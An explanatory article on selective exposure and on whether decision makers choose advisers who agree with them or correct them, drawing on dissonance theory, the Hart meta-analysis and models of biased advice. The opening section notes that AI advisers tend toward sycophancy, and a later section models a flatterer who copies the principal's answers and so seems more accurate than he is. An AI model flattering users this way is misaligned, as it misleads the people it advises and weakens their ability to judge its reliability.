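# Selective exposure and the choice of advisers who agree

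## What selective exposure is and how it is measured

In psychology, selective exposure means choosing information or sources in a way that depends on what one already believes, values or has done. Usually this is a preference for agreement. For example, a voter picks the newspaper that backs her party, or a manager who has just signed with a supplier reads its good reviews and skips the bad ones. The idea goes back at least to Francis Bacon in 1620, but it became prominent in psychology only after 1957, when Leon Festinger built it into his theory of cognitive dissonance. *A New Look at Selective-Exposure Effects*, a review of later findings, reports that the preference makes decisions turn out worse. Most of the research concerns articles and speeches, but the same question arises about advisers. Some advisers are now AI systems, which tend to agree with, validate or flatter their users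 beyond what the facts warrant, a tendency called sycophancy.

A principal, the person who chooses an adviser and makes the decision, may have to choose between an affirming adviser, who supports her view whether or not it is right, and a correcting adviser, who tells her when she is wrong. The two will give her much the same advice as long as she is right, so they differ only when she is about to make a mistake. The correcting adviser can help her then only if she has already chosen that adviser. Making advisers more accurate or more candid is therefore only part of the problem. The other part is whether people who make decisions would choose AI advisers that correct them over ones that affirm them. The oldest evidence on this question comes from a fairly simple laboratory test.

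### The choice test

*Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct*, a 2009 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) by Hart, Albarracín and colleagues, distinguishes three things people might want to protect. An attitude is an evaluation, such as approving of President Obama. A belief links something to an attribute, such as thinking that Obama is honest. A behavior is an overt act, such as voting for him. Information is congenial to a person if it supports one of their attitudes, beliefs or behaviors, and uncongenial if it challenges one. Someone who chooses more congenial than uncongenial information when both are available shows a congeniality bias. The opposite pattern also occurs and is called an uncongeniality bias.

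In the standard test, the participant first states a view or makes a decision. She might give her opinion on abortion, report whether she smokes, or decide whether the defendant in a mock trial is guilty. The experimenter then shows her a list of article titles or abstracts on the same issue, typically half for her side and half against. She picks the ones she would like to read, and the experimenter counts how many she picked from each side.

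The list has to contain both sides. If Nixon's supporters paid little attention to anti-Nixon news, they may have been avoiding it, or they may have paid little attention to any news. For this reason, Hart and colleagues left out studies that offered only one side.

Adams ran one of the first such tests in 1961, using speeches instead of articles. Mothers said whether heredity or environment mattered more in a child's development, and could then choose to hear a speech for either position, or decline. Soley (1981) reports in *A Set Theory Investigation of the Selective Exposure Hypothesis*, a dissertation reviewing the early experiments, that 22 of 30 mothers in one group and 19 of 24 in the other chose the speech that agreed with them.

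This result is less decisive than it looks, because only four of the mothers favoured heredity and Adams did not analyse their choices. So the finding covers only the mothers who believed in environment, who wanted to hear more about it. The psychologists Freedman and Sears objected that a talk on environment is more useful to a parent, since a talk on heredity would contain little advice. Soley found this explanation convoluted, because a mother who believed that heredity determines everything ought to see no use in a talk on environment. His objection is reasonable, but testing it would take many more mothers who favoured heredity than the four in Adams's study.

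Counting choices is the most direct measure. Some researchers instead ask people to rate or rank their interest, or time how long they read. Rankings can't separate seeking from avoidance, as Rhine pointed out in 1967 about a study of smokers. Smokers gave the title "Smoking Does Not Lead to Lung Cancer" an average rank of 3.44, and non-smokers gave it 8.72, which could mean that smokers sought the article out or that non-smokers avoided it. An earlier experiment by Brock and Balloun came closer to separating the two. They played recorded messages through static, which listeners could clear briefly by pressing a button, and listeners pressed more often for messages that fitted their own habits of smoking or churchgoing.

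Results also depend on how many items are offered and how many participants may choose. Fischer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, in *Selective exposure and information quantity*, attributed some of the contradictions in the literature to the number of items offered. With ten items, people who had made a decision systematically preferred those that agreed with it. Fischer, Jonas and colleagues, in *Selective exposure to information*, found in one experiment that limiting how many items participants could choose increased their preference for supporting ones. A principal who hires one of two advisers has a very short list and a very strict limit, so results from longer lists of articles may not apply to her in any simple way.

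Hart and colleagues put counts and ratings on one scale by converting everything into an effect size called d, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation (roughly, how far individual scores typically lie from their average). If people rate their interest in congenial articles at 6 on average and in uncongenial ones at 5, and the ratings have a standard deviation of 2, then d is 0.5. For an either-or choice like the one Adams offered, the calculation starts from the odds. Nineteen mothers against five gives odds of 3.8 to 1. The natural logarithm of 3.8 is about 1.34, and dividing that by 1.81 gives 0.74. A correction for small samples lowers this to 0.71, the value Hart and colleagues list. For the group with 22 out of 30, d is about 0.55. A positive d means a preference for congenial information, a negative d means a preference for uncongenial information, and zero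 means no preference.

The average d across the literature is 0.36, which *Preference-driven biases in decision makers' information search and evaluation* restates as 1.92 supporting items chosen for every opposing one. At that ratio, about a third of the items people choose oppose their view.

### Why people would prefer agreement

Festinger explains selective exposure as a way of avoiding the discomfort of dissonance. Two pieces of knowledge are dissonant when they do not fit together, as when someone stands unprotected in the rain and is not getting wet. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Festinger, 1962) compares this state to hunger, because it pushes a person to relieve it, such as by changing an opinion or finding new reasons for what she has done. Festinger (1957) had already proposed that a person will also avoid situations and information likely to increase the dissonance.

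Festinger concluded that people start defending a choice only after they have made it and the outcome is clear. Before that, in a phrase Soley quotes, their search for information is "objective and impartial". Festinger's evidence was an experiment by Jon Jecker, in which high school girls rated twelve hit records, chose one of two middling ones as a gift, and then rated all twelve again. Jecker had told all the girls that there was a slight chance of getting both. Girls who received only the record they had chosen now liked it more and the rejected one less. Girls who received both, or who did not yet know whether they would, showed no systematic change.

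If that is right, a principal who has announced her policy has a special reason to avoid an adviser that corrects her, which she did not have before making up her mind. The line is hard to draw in practice because people seldom come to a decision with no view. Hart and colleagues list effort, free choice and having explained a view to others as things that deepen commitment to it, and all of these can be present well before a person formally makes a decision.

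The records experiment is also about how much people like what they chose, rather than what they choose to read. The evidence for Festinger's theory is less consistent for reading choices. Soley reports that when Jecker timed how long people spent reading about possible partners, those who had already chosen showed no significant preference for information that supported their choice.

The theory also implies that people should seek agreement more after their views are challenged. An experiment by Frey, which Hart and colleagues describe, supports this. Participants decided whether to extend a store manager's contract, and those who then had to read material against their decision later showed a stronger congeniality bias than those who had read material in its favor. Adams's study of mothers fits the theory less well. The group of 30 had heard a speech before choosing, and they chose agreement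 slightly less often than the group of 24 (73% against 79%). Soley reports that the smaller group had heard nothing, while Hart and colleagues report that it had heard a speech on its own side. Neither version shows the difference Festinger predicts, but the groups are too small for the result to be strong evidence for or against the theory.

Soley mainly objected that the early experimenters inferred dissonance from the choices it was supposed to explain, with no independent measure of it. Festinger also allowed that people would seek out opposing information at the highest levels of dissonance, so a result in either direction could count as support. Soley preferred the explanation that people pick what they readily recognise. He measured how familiar participants were with various political figures and how similar to them they felt. Two weeks later, he left each participant in a room with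 books attributed to those figures. Similarity was only a marginally significant predictor of their choices, but familiarity accounted for more than half of the variation. A principal might likewise keep an agreeable adviser mostly because she knows him.

Hart and colleagues use a broader scheme in which two motives compete. Defense motivation is the wish to protect one's existing attitudes, beliefs and behavior from challenge, and accuracy motivation is the wish to reach a correct view. An advantage of this scheme is that the two motives sometimes predict different choices. A well-informed opponent is more threatening than an ignorant one, so someone motivated by defense should avoid an expert who disagrees and worry less about an amateur, while someone motivated by accuracy should seek out the expert. Accuracy motivation should also lead a person expecting a debate to ask for the other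 side's arguments, because she can use them to prepare.

Hart and colleagues set aside a third motive, the wish to form and keep good relations with others, because too few studies had tested it properly. This omission probably matters little when people choose articles, but it could matter more when they choose advisers, since a principal may have to meet the person she picks face to face.

### Neighbouring effects

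The choice test measures only which adviser a person selects, and several other things can keep her views in place after that. She may find faults in the correcting adviser's memo that she would have forgiven in a friendlier one, which is biased interpretation. She may read it fairly but later remember only the parts that suited her, which is biased memory. Hart and colleagues excluded studies of both. Or she may understand and remember the memo but give it too little weight when she revises her estimate. A clearer or better argued memo might have more effect in these three cases, because she reads it, but not if she never hires the adviser who would write it.

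Choosing a source also differs from choosing a question. Someone who suspects that a new acquaintance is an extravert may ask whether he enjoys parties, but the acquaintance can still say no. Psychologists call asking questions that fit a suspicion positive hypothesis testing. Hart and colleagues excluded it from their analysis because such questions don't guarantee an answer that confirms the suspicion.

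The concept most often confused with selective exposure in the early research is de facto exposure, in which people hear mainly agreement because most of what surrounds them agrees with them. Repetto (2023), in *Attitudes in a Polarized World*, describes both, with segregation supplying like-minded company and people's own selectivity adding to it. In one example of selective exposure, Dick Cheney, when he was Vice President of the United States, reportedly required the television in his hotel rooms to be on a conservative news channel before he arrived. A guest who watches the same channel because the hotel carries no other is experiencing de facto exposure, and her viewing doesn't show what she would have chosen.

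### The dispute of 1965 to 1986

Freedman and Sears centred their 1965 review on this last distinction. They found that audiences in natural settings did mostly receive information they agreed with, but this was because most of the information around them was congenial. According to Soley's summary of the review, three of fourteen laboratory studies, in which people could choose freely, supported the hypothesis. The other eleven showed no preference, unclear results or a preference for the opposing side. Freedman and Sears advised their colleagues to turn to other questions, and many did so for some years.

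Soley replied in 1981 that the reviewers had confused two hypotheses. The first is that people seek information that fits a decision they have just made in the laboratory, and the second is that they seek information that fits attitudes they already held. In 33 laboratory studies, he found almost no evidence for the first and a good deal for the second. Fischer and colleagues' later findings with lists of ten count against his dismissal of the first.

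By the mid-1980s, opinion had shifted in Festinger's favor. Cotton (1985) reviewed 29 research reports and Frey (1986) reviewed 34, and both concluded that considerable evidence supported him under some conditions, such as when people were strongly committed to their view. Both also noted that people prefer information that is unfamiliar or useful for a coming task. A test that does not control for these preferences can miss the bias or find one that is not there.

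## When choosing an adviser who agrees is reasonable

Dissonance and defense motivation explain selective exposure by something other than the wish to be right. But a principal who cares only about making the right decision may still do best with an adviser who leans her way. In *The value of biased information*, Calvert (1985) modelled political advice as something that reduces uncertainty but often takes effort to obtain and absorb, and is sometimes wrong. He concluded that a rational decision maker should, under certain reasonable circumstances, practise selective exposure. The result doesn't require biased advice to take less effort than other advice, or to be more pleasant to hear.

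Advice is useful only if it can change what the principal does. For example, a manager gains nothing by asking her adviser about a contract she will renew whatever he says.

### An example with three advisers

Suppose a principal has to choose between options A and B, and A is better with probability 0.7. Without advice, she picks A and is right 70% of the time. She can hire one adviser, who will tell her only "A" or "B". Each of the three candidates knows the right answer in 60% of cases. In the other 40%, the pro-A adviser says A, the pro-B adviser says B, and the neutral adviser tosses a coin.

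The neutral adviser is therefore right 80% of the time, whichever option is best. The pro-A adviser always says A when A is best, and says B 60% of the time when B is best. The reverse is true of the pro-B adviser. If the principal follows the advice, her results are as follows.

| Adviser | Right when A is best | Right when B is best | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (she picks A) | 100% | 0% | 70% |
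| Neutral | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Pro-A | 100% | 60% | 88% |
| Pro-B | 60% | 100% | 72% |

If A and B were equally likely to be best, all three advisers would be right 80% of the time. The pro-A adviser does better here because he errs only when B is best, which is less common (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.88). The pro-B adviser errs only when A is best, which is more common, so he is barely better than no adviser (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.72). In *How Do People Choose Between Biased Information Sources?*, Charness, Oprea and Yuksel (2018) prove the general result for two sources that are equally prone to false reports in opposite directions. They add that the intuition to choose a neutral source can be misguided for the same reason.

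The pro-A adviser says B in 18% of all cases, and B is best every time. When the neutral adviser says B, he has only a 63% chance of being right. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied this part of Calvert's argument to foreign policy, where leaders have to answer for their mistakes. She argued that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser alerts a leader to the dangers of a proposal in a way that a neutral adviser cannot. A flatterer who said A in every case would never give such a warning, and the principal would have a 70% chance of choosing correctly.

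The pro-A adviser's advantage also disappears if his rival knows enough. The pro-A adviser misleads her in 12% of all cases (0.3 × 0.4). A pro-B adviser who wrongly said B in 15% of the cases where A is best would mislead her in 10.5% of all cases (0.7 × 0.15), so she should hire him instead. In *Audi Alteram Partem*, Montanari and Nunnari (2024) study such sources, which tell the truth when they know it and otherwise report the answer they favor. They conclude that the supportive source is the better choice unless the opposing one is sufficiently more reliable. If she is 70% confident in A, this means the pro-B adviser's error rate when A is best must be less than three sevenths of the pro-A adviser's when B is best.

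### When advisers err by staying silent

Now suppose the advisers never say anything false but sometimes say nothing. One of them reports only evidence for B. When B is best, he produces conclusive evidence 60% of the time, and otherwise he stays silent. The principal picks A unless she hears from him, and she is right 88% of the time.

Another adviser reports only evidence for A, and he finds it in 60% of the cases where A is best. He says nothing in 58% of all cases, made up of 30% where B is best and 28% where A is best, so she should pick B when he is silent. If she does, she is right in 72% of all cases. If she overlooks what his silence means and always picks A, she is right in 70%, the same as with no adviser.

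When advisers err by staying silent, a person should hire the one who looks for evidence against her view. Charness and colleagues also prove this for sources that can reveal either answer but reveal one more often.

The adviser who gives her 88% provides the same information in both results, although the results seem to point in opposite directions. The pro-A adviser says "A" whenever A is best, and in 40% of the cases where B is best. The adviser who reports only evidence for B is silent in exactly the cases where the pro-A adviser says "A". Either way, she can believe the adviser's warnings. He may be a loyal colleague who admits a problem only when he is sure of it, or an auditor who speaks only when he has proof.

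The case for a like-minded adviser also depends on the advice being very crude. If the three advisers in the first example could say "I don't know", she would pick A whenever they said it, and be right 88% of the time with any of them. In *Media Bias in the Marketplace*, a review of theories of media bias, Gentzkow, Shapiro and Stone (2014) limit Calvert's argument in a similar way. It applies to what they call filtering, in which a source has to select or summarise its information, as a newspaper does when it endorses a candidate. It doesn't apply to outright distortion, because a reader who wants only to be right cannot do better with a distorted report than with a truthful one. The argument is therefore weaker for an adviser who can explain at length what he knows and how sure he is, as a consultant or an AI system can.

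### How closely the adviser should share her preferences

A principal and her adviser may agree on the facts but want different things. Gentzkow and colleagues point out that acting on a yes-or-no recommendation amounts to delegating the decision. The principal therefore wants an adviser whose threshold for saying yes is the same as hers.

In *Learning and signalling by advisor selection*, Letterie and Swank (1997) built on Calvert's work by modelling a policy maker who is considering a project. The project would bring her a known benefit plus an uncertain amount that only the advisers can observe. Suppose the known benefit is 4 and the uncertain amount is equally likely to be anything from −10 to +10. Without advice, she goes ahead and gains 4 on average.

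An adviser with the same known benefit recommends the project whenever the uncertain amount is above −4, which is exactly when she would want it. With him, her average gain rises to 4.9. An adviser whose known benefit is 0 talks her out of some projects she would have been glad of, and one whose known benefit is 8 recommends some she will regret. Either of them leaves her with an average gain of 4.5, so the best adviser is exactly as keen on the project as she is. If an adviser's known benefit is below −2, he objects so readily that she should ignore his objections.

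This changes if she also has to persuade other people. Letterie and Swank add a parliament that must approve the project. If the deciding member is only mildly against it, a recommendation from the like-minded adviser is enough. If he is strongly against it, she should choose an adviser whose views are closer to his, because he will find a more sceptical adviser's recommendation more convincing. However, this adviser will also recommend against some projects that she wants.

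Advisers can also differ in how much they know. Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025), in *The Choice of Political Advisors*, consider a leader who cares only about good decisions and can consult an aligned adviser, a better informed but more biased one, or both. If she starts with both and the informed adviser becomes more biased, she may drop the aligned adviser first, because this keeps the informed one truthful. She switches to the aligned adviser only if the informed one's bias grows further.

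### How reasonable choices can keep a wrong belief in place

A principal can follow all of these rules and still end up confidently wrong. *The Self-Perpetuation of Biased Beliefs* (Suen, 2004) starts from the observation that overcoming a strong belief takes strong contrary evidence. An adviser who recommends the alternative on slight grounds is therefore of little use to someone already inclined the other way. In the example, a principal who was 75% sure of A would gain nothing from the pro-B adviser, because his saying "B" would no longer change her choice. At 85%, the neutral adviser would be useless too, but the pro-A adviser could still raise her chance of being right from 85% to 94%.

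According to Suen, people who choose like-minded advisers for this reason will tend to hear advice that reinforces their beliefs, and their opinions can polarise. In the example, a principal who is 70% sure of A and hears "A" from the pro-A adviser should become about 85% sure. Her colleague, who is only 30% sure of A, hires the pro-B adviser and should lower her estimate to about 15% if she hears "B". If A is in fact best, the first principal will always hear "A", while her colleague will hear "B" in 40% of cases. In those cases, their estimates move from 40 to about 71 points apart, although neither has made a mistake in reasoning.

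More advice would eventually bring them to agree, but each further opinion helps them less. Suppose the first principal can keep consulting new pro-A advisers whose mistakes are independent. The first consultation raises her chance of being right by 18 points. If that adviser says "A", a second consultation raises it by about 9 points, and if the second adviser also says "A", a third raises it by about 4. If a consultation costs her the equivalent of 5 points, she should stop after hearing "A" twice. When B is best, she will hear "A" twice in 16% of cases and remain 94% sure of the wrong option. Suen concludes more generally that learning takes longer, and that the bias can become permanent if information is costly.

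The calculations also assume that her initial 70% is correct. If A is best in only 30% of cases, she chooses correctly 72% of the time with the pro-A adviser and 88% of the time with the pro-B adviser, so she has hired the wrong one. Gentzkow and colleagues therefore distinguish people who want different outcomes from people who hold different beliefs. Someone who leans toward A because she would gain more from it is well served by an adviser who leans the same way. If people lean in different directions because they disagree about the facts, at least some of them are making systematic mistakes, and the advisers they would choose may not be the best for them.

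### Agreement as a sign of accuracy

In the examples, the principal knows how often each adviser is wrong. In practice she often has to judge this for herself, and she may never get feedback on whether the advice was correct. Jaquiery and Yeung explain in *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy* that she can still learn something from how often an adviser agrees with her, because independent judgments tend to agree when they reflect the same truth and differ when each person makes separate errors.

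Take questions with two possible answers. The principal is right with probability p and the adviser with probability q, and their errors are independent. They agree if both are right, which has probability pq, or if both are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − q). The probability that they agree is therefore

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)q.

If someone is right 70% of the time, she will agree with an 80%-accurate adviser in 62% of cases and with a 60%-accurate one in 54%. Agreement rises with the adviser's accuracy as long as she does better than chance herself. If she is only guessing, she will agree with every adviser half the time and learn nothing about their accuracy.

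Even under these conditions, agreement is a weak signal of accuracy. A difference of 20 points in accuracy produces a difference of only 8 points in agreement. She would need to make about 300 decisions with each adviser for that difference to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out chance. With feedback, she would need about 40.

Agreement is not a reliable sign of accuracy if the adviser's errors are not independent of the principal's. If she is right 70% of the time, an adviser who learned from the same faulty textbook and makes exactly her mistakes will always agree with her, but he too will be right only 70% of the time. Flattery has a similar effect. Suppose an adviser copies the principal's answer 80% of the time and otherwise gives his own judgment, which is 80% accurate. He agrees with her in 92.4% of cases (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.62) but is right in only 72% (0.8 × 0.7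 + 0.2 × 0.8). If she chooses by agreement, she will prefer him to an honest adviser of the same ability, who agrees with her in 62% of cases and is right in 80%.

In principle, she could notice that something is wrong. An adviser with independent errors can't agree with her more than 70% of the time, even if he is always right, because she is wrong the other 30%. An agreement rate of 92.4% is therefore impossible unless his answers depend on hers or he shares her leanings. But to notice this, she would have to know how often she is wrong. If she thinks she is right 95% of the time, she will calculate from the same formula that the flatterer is about 97% accurate.

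An adviser who often agrees with the principal isn't necessarily flattering her. In the first example, the pro-A adviser supports the principal's initial choice in 82% of cases and is right in 88%. Without feedback, the principal may be unable to tell a useful like-minded adviser from one who mostly repeats what she thinks.

### Why subordinates become yes-men

A principal who promotes whoever agrees with her most also gives honest advisers a reason to start copying her. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed how this can happen in firms that use subjective performance evaluation, where a supervisor judges how well someone has done. The firm rewards workers for good evaluations to encourage effort, but this also gives them a reason to report what the supervisor already believes, even if the supervisor doesn't enjoy flattery.

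Prendergast found that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay so that its workers stay honest. He also expected conformity to lead to more centralised decisions. Ewerhart and Schmitz, in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, reply that firms don't have to choose between effort and honesty, because under what they call integrity contracts the worker does the work and truthfully reports what he finds. This shows that firms can avoid yes-men in theory, but only if they design their rewards carefully, which a principal who simply keeps the adviser who agrees with her most has not done.

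### Telling reasonable choice from bias

The standard choice test from the early research provides little evidence about which of these explanations is correct. Someone who picks an article from its title usually doesn't know how often its author is wrong, or whether the author is more likely to say something false or leave something out. So some of the choices behind the average preference for congenial information could have been sensible given what people believed.

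Researchers can better test whether a principal wants accuracy or confirmation by varying how advisers err. A principal who wants to be right should choose the supportive adviser when errors are false reports and the opposing one when errors are silences, while a principal who wants confirmation will choose the supportive adviser both times. Researchers cannot tell the two apart using false reports alone, so Charness and colleagues included both kinds of error in their laboratory experiment. Researchers can also gradually make the opposing adviser more reliable and see when people switch. Someone who believes A is 70% likely is giving up accuracy for agreement if they switch only when the opposing adviser's error rate is far below three sevenths of the supportive adviser's.

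Feedback tests whether people use agreement as a substitute for accuracy. If they do, their preference for agreement should fade once they can see who is right. If they like agreement for its own sake, the preference should persist, at least when the adviser who agrees with them more is not much less accurate. Gentzkow and colleagues call this liking psychological utility and show that it can lead people to choose distorted reports, which someone who cared only about accuracy would have no reason to prefer.

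They also list a third explanation, reputation, in which people trust a source more when what it says fits what they already believe. This can be reasonable too. Suppose the principal thinks her adviser is equally likely to be 80% or 60% accurate. If he disagrees with her once, the formula for agreement implies that she should lower the chance that he is 80% accurate from 50% to 45%. Telling people exactly how often each adviser errs removes this reason, so any remaining preference for agreement needs another explanation.

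Someone who fails all of these tests may still want to be right rather than to defend her views. She may misjudge which adviser would help her more, since few people would work out what an adviser's silence implies. To distinguish this mistake from defense motivation, researchers can ask about something participants have no stake in, such as the color of a ball drawn from an urn. If people still choose the supportive adviser when he is the worse choice, they are probably not doing so to protect an existing view.

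## The meta-analysis of information choice

Pooling many choice tests can show when people's preference for agreement grows, fades or reverses, while a single test doesn't establish why they have it. Hart and colleagues searched for reports until February 2008 and gathered 67, which contained 91 studies. They split these studies into 300 groups, with just under 8,000 participants in total. A group is usually the participants in one condition of an experiment, such as those who expected to take part in a debate, so one study can include several groups.

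Hart and colleagues excluded 15 articles whose studies offered only one side or only neutral material, and 7 that lacked the necessary statistics. They also excluded studies of groups searching for information together, so the results don't cover a board or cabinet that chooses its advice jointly.

*Preference-driven biases in decision makers' information search and evaluation* too narrowly describes the 91 studies as tests of a bias that follows a choice. Of the groups in those studies, 65% started from a behavior, which includes decisions, but 21% started from an attitude and 14% from a belief. The preference for agreement was weakest for behavior (d = 0.29) and strongest for beliefs (d = 0.53), although this difference disappeared once Hart and colleagues accounted for how closely each issue touched people's values. A principal may therefore be drawn to agreement before she has made a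 decision.

### The average and the spread around it

The average of 0.36 (95% confidence interval 0.34 to 0.39) comes from a fixed-effects analysis, which assumes that every study estimates the same underlying preference. A random-effects analysis, which assumes that the underlying preference differs from one setting to another, gives 0.38 (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.44).

The second assumption fits the data much better. Hart and colleagues report a Q statistic of 1,355, and it would be about 299 if the groups differed only by chance. By this measure, chance accounts for a little over a fifth of the variation. The highest d in their list is 3.32, for committed smokers in an experiment Brock published in 1965, and the lowest is −1.50, for people who had just received support for their view. In roughly 80 of the 300 groups, d was below zero, meaning people leaned toward the opposing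 side.

Results can vary widely within one laboratory. In an experiment by Fischer, Jonas and colleagues, participants decided whether to extend a fictitious manager's contract and could then choose only a limited amount of further information. The preference for information that supported their decision had a d of 2.22 among participants who could concentrate and −0.34 among those whom the experimenters distracted. This suggests that the preference takes some thought, at least in that setting, but the variation also makes the average a poor guide to what a particular principal will do.

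### What strengthens and weakens the preference

Hart and colleagues coded every group for features that might strengthen defense or accuracy motivation. The table gives the fixed-effects averages. The last column shows whether the difference between levels is also statistically reliable under random effects, a stricter test.

| Feature | d (number of groups) | Reliable under random effects? |
|---|---|---|
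| Link to lasting values | Strong 0.51 (120), weak 0.24 (180) | Yes |
| Commitment to the view | High 0.43 (54), moderate 0.24 (57), low 0.15 (9) | Yes |
| Closed-mindedness | High 0.69 (6), low 0.11 (6) | Only in studies that measured it |
| Confidence in the view | High 0.23 (36), moderate 0.37 (224), low 0.45 (40) | Borderline |
| Expertise of the sources | High 0.41 (173), moderate 0.37 (100), low 0.00 (23) | Yes |
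| More useful side | Congenial 0.54 (17), neither 0.38 (272), uncongenial −0.39 (11) | Yes |
| Information received before choosing | Challenging 0.27 (24), balanced or none 0.38 (257), supportive 0.16 (19) | No |
| Personal outcome at stake | Yes 0.39 (102), no 0.35 (198) | Yes, with a wider gap |
| Decision still reversible | Yes 0.37 (114), no 0.36 (186) | Yes, with a wider gap |
| Type of issue | Religion and values 0.48 (51), politics 0.46 (72), personal matters 0.36 (69), buying, games and betting 0.27 (38), business 0.20 (70) | Yes |

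Most of these comparisons are between different studies, so other differences between the studies could explain the results. Hart and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only studies that compared different levels of a feature within the same study. The commitment figures in the table come from this narrower set. The pattern was mostly the same, and the gap for values was even wider (0.80 against 0.33), although there were only six groups on each side of the comparison. When they entered all the features into one random-effects analysis, four remained reliable: values, commitment, expertise and which side was more useful.

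Values have a large practical effect. A d of 0.51 corresponds to about 2.5 supporting items for every opposing one, and a d of 0.24 to about 1.5. For business decisions the ratio is about 1.4. So a principal choosing a supplier is probably considerably more open to an adviser who disagrees than one setting policy on abortion. The type of issue seems to matter mainly because some issues involve people's values more than others, since the differences between types were no longer reliable after Hart and colleagues adjusted for the other features.

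Hart and colleagues counted several different things as commitment, including effort, having justified a view, thoughts of one's own death (which strengthen attachment to a worldview), and expecting to justify one's view to an audience. The last is a form of accountability, which could just as well encourage a person to find out whether she is right.

People who were sure of their view showed less bias. Hart and colleagues attribute this to defensive confidence, meaning that people who believe they can answer the other side's arguments have less reason to avoid them. But their coding also counted a good mood or low anxiety as confidence, and reviewers in 1965 and 1985 had found no relationship between confidence and the bias. Some individual experiments have found less bias among confident people, and others have found more. Confidence and commitment also often occur together and have opposite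 effects, so a principal who is certain of a policy her career depends on could be more or less biased than average.

The meta-analysis found little evidence for two predictions of dissonance theory. The theory implies that a challenge should make people seek more agreement, as Frey found in his experiment with the store manager. Across all the studies, however, people whose views had just been challenged showed no more bias than people whose views had not. Receiving support reduced the bias, but this difference was not reliable under random effects or in the narrower set of studies.

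The theory's other failed prediction was that people would defend a decision more strongly once they could no longer change it. Under random effects, the bias was larger when they could still change it (0.47 against 0.32). Frey (1981) had found the opposite in an experiment that varied whether decisions were reversible. Hart and colleagues excluded that experiment, saying it offered only congenial information, but Frey's abstract reports preferences between supporting and opposing information. Including it might have narrowed the gap a little. The gap was no longer reliable after adjustment for the other features, so it would be rash to assume that a principal will be either more or less open while she can still change her decision.

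### Expert sources

The preference for agreement was about 0.4 when articles came from experts and zero when they came from novices or peers. Hart and colleagues take this as evidence that defense motivation matters more than accuracy motivation when people choose between sources.

This reading is difficult to establish because the articles on both sides came from equally expert sources in almost every study, and the correlation between the two sides' ratings was 0.96. The result could therefore mean that people avoid experts who disagree, or only that they are attracted to experts who agree, since both would raise d.

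Only two experiments in the meta-analysis, both by Frey, varied the expertise of supporting and opposing sources separately. The sources included an economics professor and a 15-year-old student. When the supporting articles came from experts, d averaged 0.50 across the four groups, compared with 0.06 when they came from amateurs. When the opposing articles came from experts, d averaged 0.25, compared with 0.31 for amateurs. These are simple averages of the values that Hart and colleagues list. Expertise therefore made supporting articles more attractive but had little effect on the appeal of opposing ones.

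When experts opposed the participants' decision and only amateurs supported it, people still showed no real preference for the experts (d = −0.07 in one experiment and −0.01 in the other). If the same holds for advisers, better credentials would considerably improve an affirming adviser's chances of being hired but do little for a correcting adviser's. Eight groups from one researcher are weak evidence for this, but they are the only direct evidence in the collection.

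### Personal stakes

Hart and colleagues found no evidence that people were more even-handed when they had a personal outcome at stake. They coded an issue this way if it could affect the participant's own future, as with a prize for a correct decision, a choice of career or the risk of lung cancer from smoking. In the fixed-effects analysis, the bias did not differ reliably between these issues and others. In the random-effects analysis, it was larger when something was at stake (0.48 against 0.33).

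The bias was larger on issues that affected participants personally, but probably because those issues were also somewhat more likely to touch their values, not because of the stakes themselves. The difference disappeared when Hart and colleagues controlled for this. The pooled data also give no evidence that stakes reduce the bias. However, the high-stakes category is very broad. It covers both a smoker, who has a strong reason to learn the truth about cancer and a strong reason not to hear it, and someone playing for a prize, who only has a reason to learn the truth. Experiments that pay people for being right could therefore give a different result.

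Hart and colleagues cite another meta-analysis, by Noguchi, Albarracín and colleagues, which found that about a quarter of eligible people turned down a place in an HIV-prevention program. People who rarely used condoms, and so needed the program most, were more likely to refuse. Likewise, the principal who most needs an adviser to correct him may be the one most inclined to turn that adviser away. Hart and colleagues suggest making such programs less threatening, for example by calling one a "health discussion group" instead of an "HIV intervention group".

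### When the other side's arguments are more useful

Usefulness was the only feature that reversed the average. In 11 groups where opposing information was more useful for the task, d was −0.39, or about two opposing items chosen for every supporting one. Hart and colleagues treat this as the main evidence that accuracy motivation guides people's choices.

The tasks in those groups make the finding less encouraging. Four of the 11 come from a 1973 experiment by Hillis and Crano, in which participants had to prepare a case against their own opinion on abortion, so they chose material that supported the case. The average d was −0.76 for those four groups and −0.11 for the other seven. Five of those seven came from experiments in which people expected a debate, and two of the five still preferred congenial information.

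Preparing for a debate does not require a wish to be right either. A debater reads the other side's arguments to rebut them. A minister facing hostile questions in parliament might likewise ask a correcting adviser for the strongest objections to her policy. She would then at least have heard them, even if she used them only to write better answers and did not reconsider the policy.

### Choosing between two items

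The number of options also affects the result. Fischer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey found that participants preferred agreeing information when they chose from ten items, but opposing information when they chose from only two. In the first of their four studies, d was 0.46 for ten items and −0.39 for two. Across the meta-analysis, longer lists were also weakly associated with a stronger preference for agreement.

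In the fourth study, participants who focused on the quality of the information preferred information that agreed with them, even with two items (d = 0.48), while those who focused on which side it supported preferred information that disagreed with them (d = −1.29). One explanation is that people who notice the two sides try to be fair to both, while people who look for the best information tend to think that whatever agrees with them is better. Most people hiring an adviser are presumably looking for a good one, so they seem closer to the participants who focused on quality, and may prefer an adviser who agrees with them even when choosing between two.

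### How far to trust the estimates

Hart and colleagues also asked which motive explains more of the variation between groups. The seven defense features accounted for 13%, and the two accuracy features added 7%. With accuracy entered first, it accounted for 8% and defense added 13%. They conclude that defense motivation has the greater influence, and they cite the positive overall average in support.

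Neither argument is very strong. Seven features have more chances than two to explain some of the variation. The positive average does not establish defense motivation because, as Calvert and Suen showed, someone who cares only about being right may sensibly choose a source that leans her way. Together, the two sets of features account for about a fifth of the variation and chance for about another fifth, so more than half remains unexplained.

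University students made up 84% of the groups and high school students another 12%. The remaining 13 groups, which contained other adults or a mixture, had an average d of 0.66, nearly twice that of the students. Hart and colleagues suggest that older people have firmer views and more practice at avoiding challenges to them. If so, 0.36 understates the preference among older adults, including those who run companies and government departments. But the 13 groups may differ from the students in other ways. For example, researchers may have recruited some of their members for their strong beliefs.

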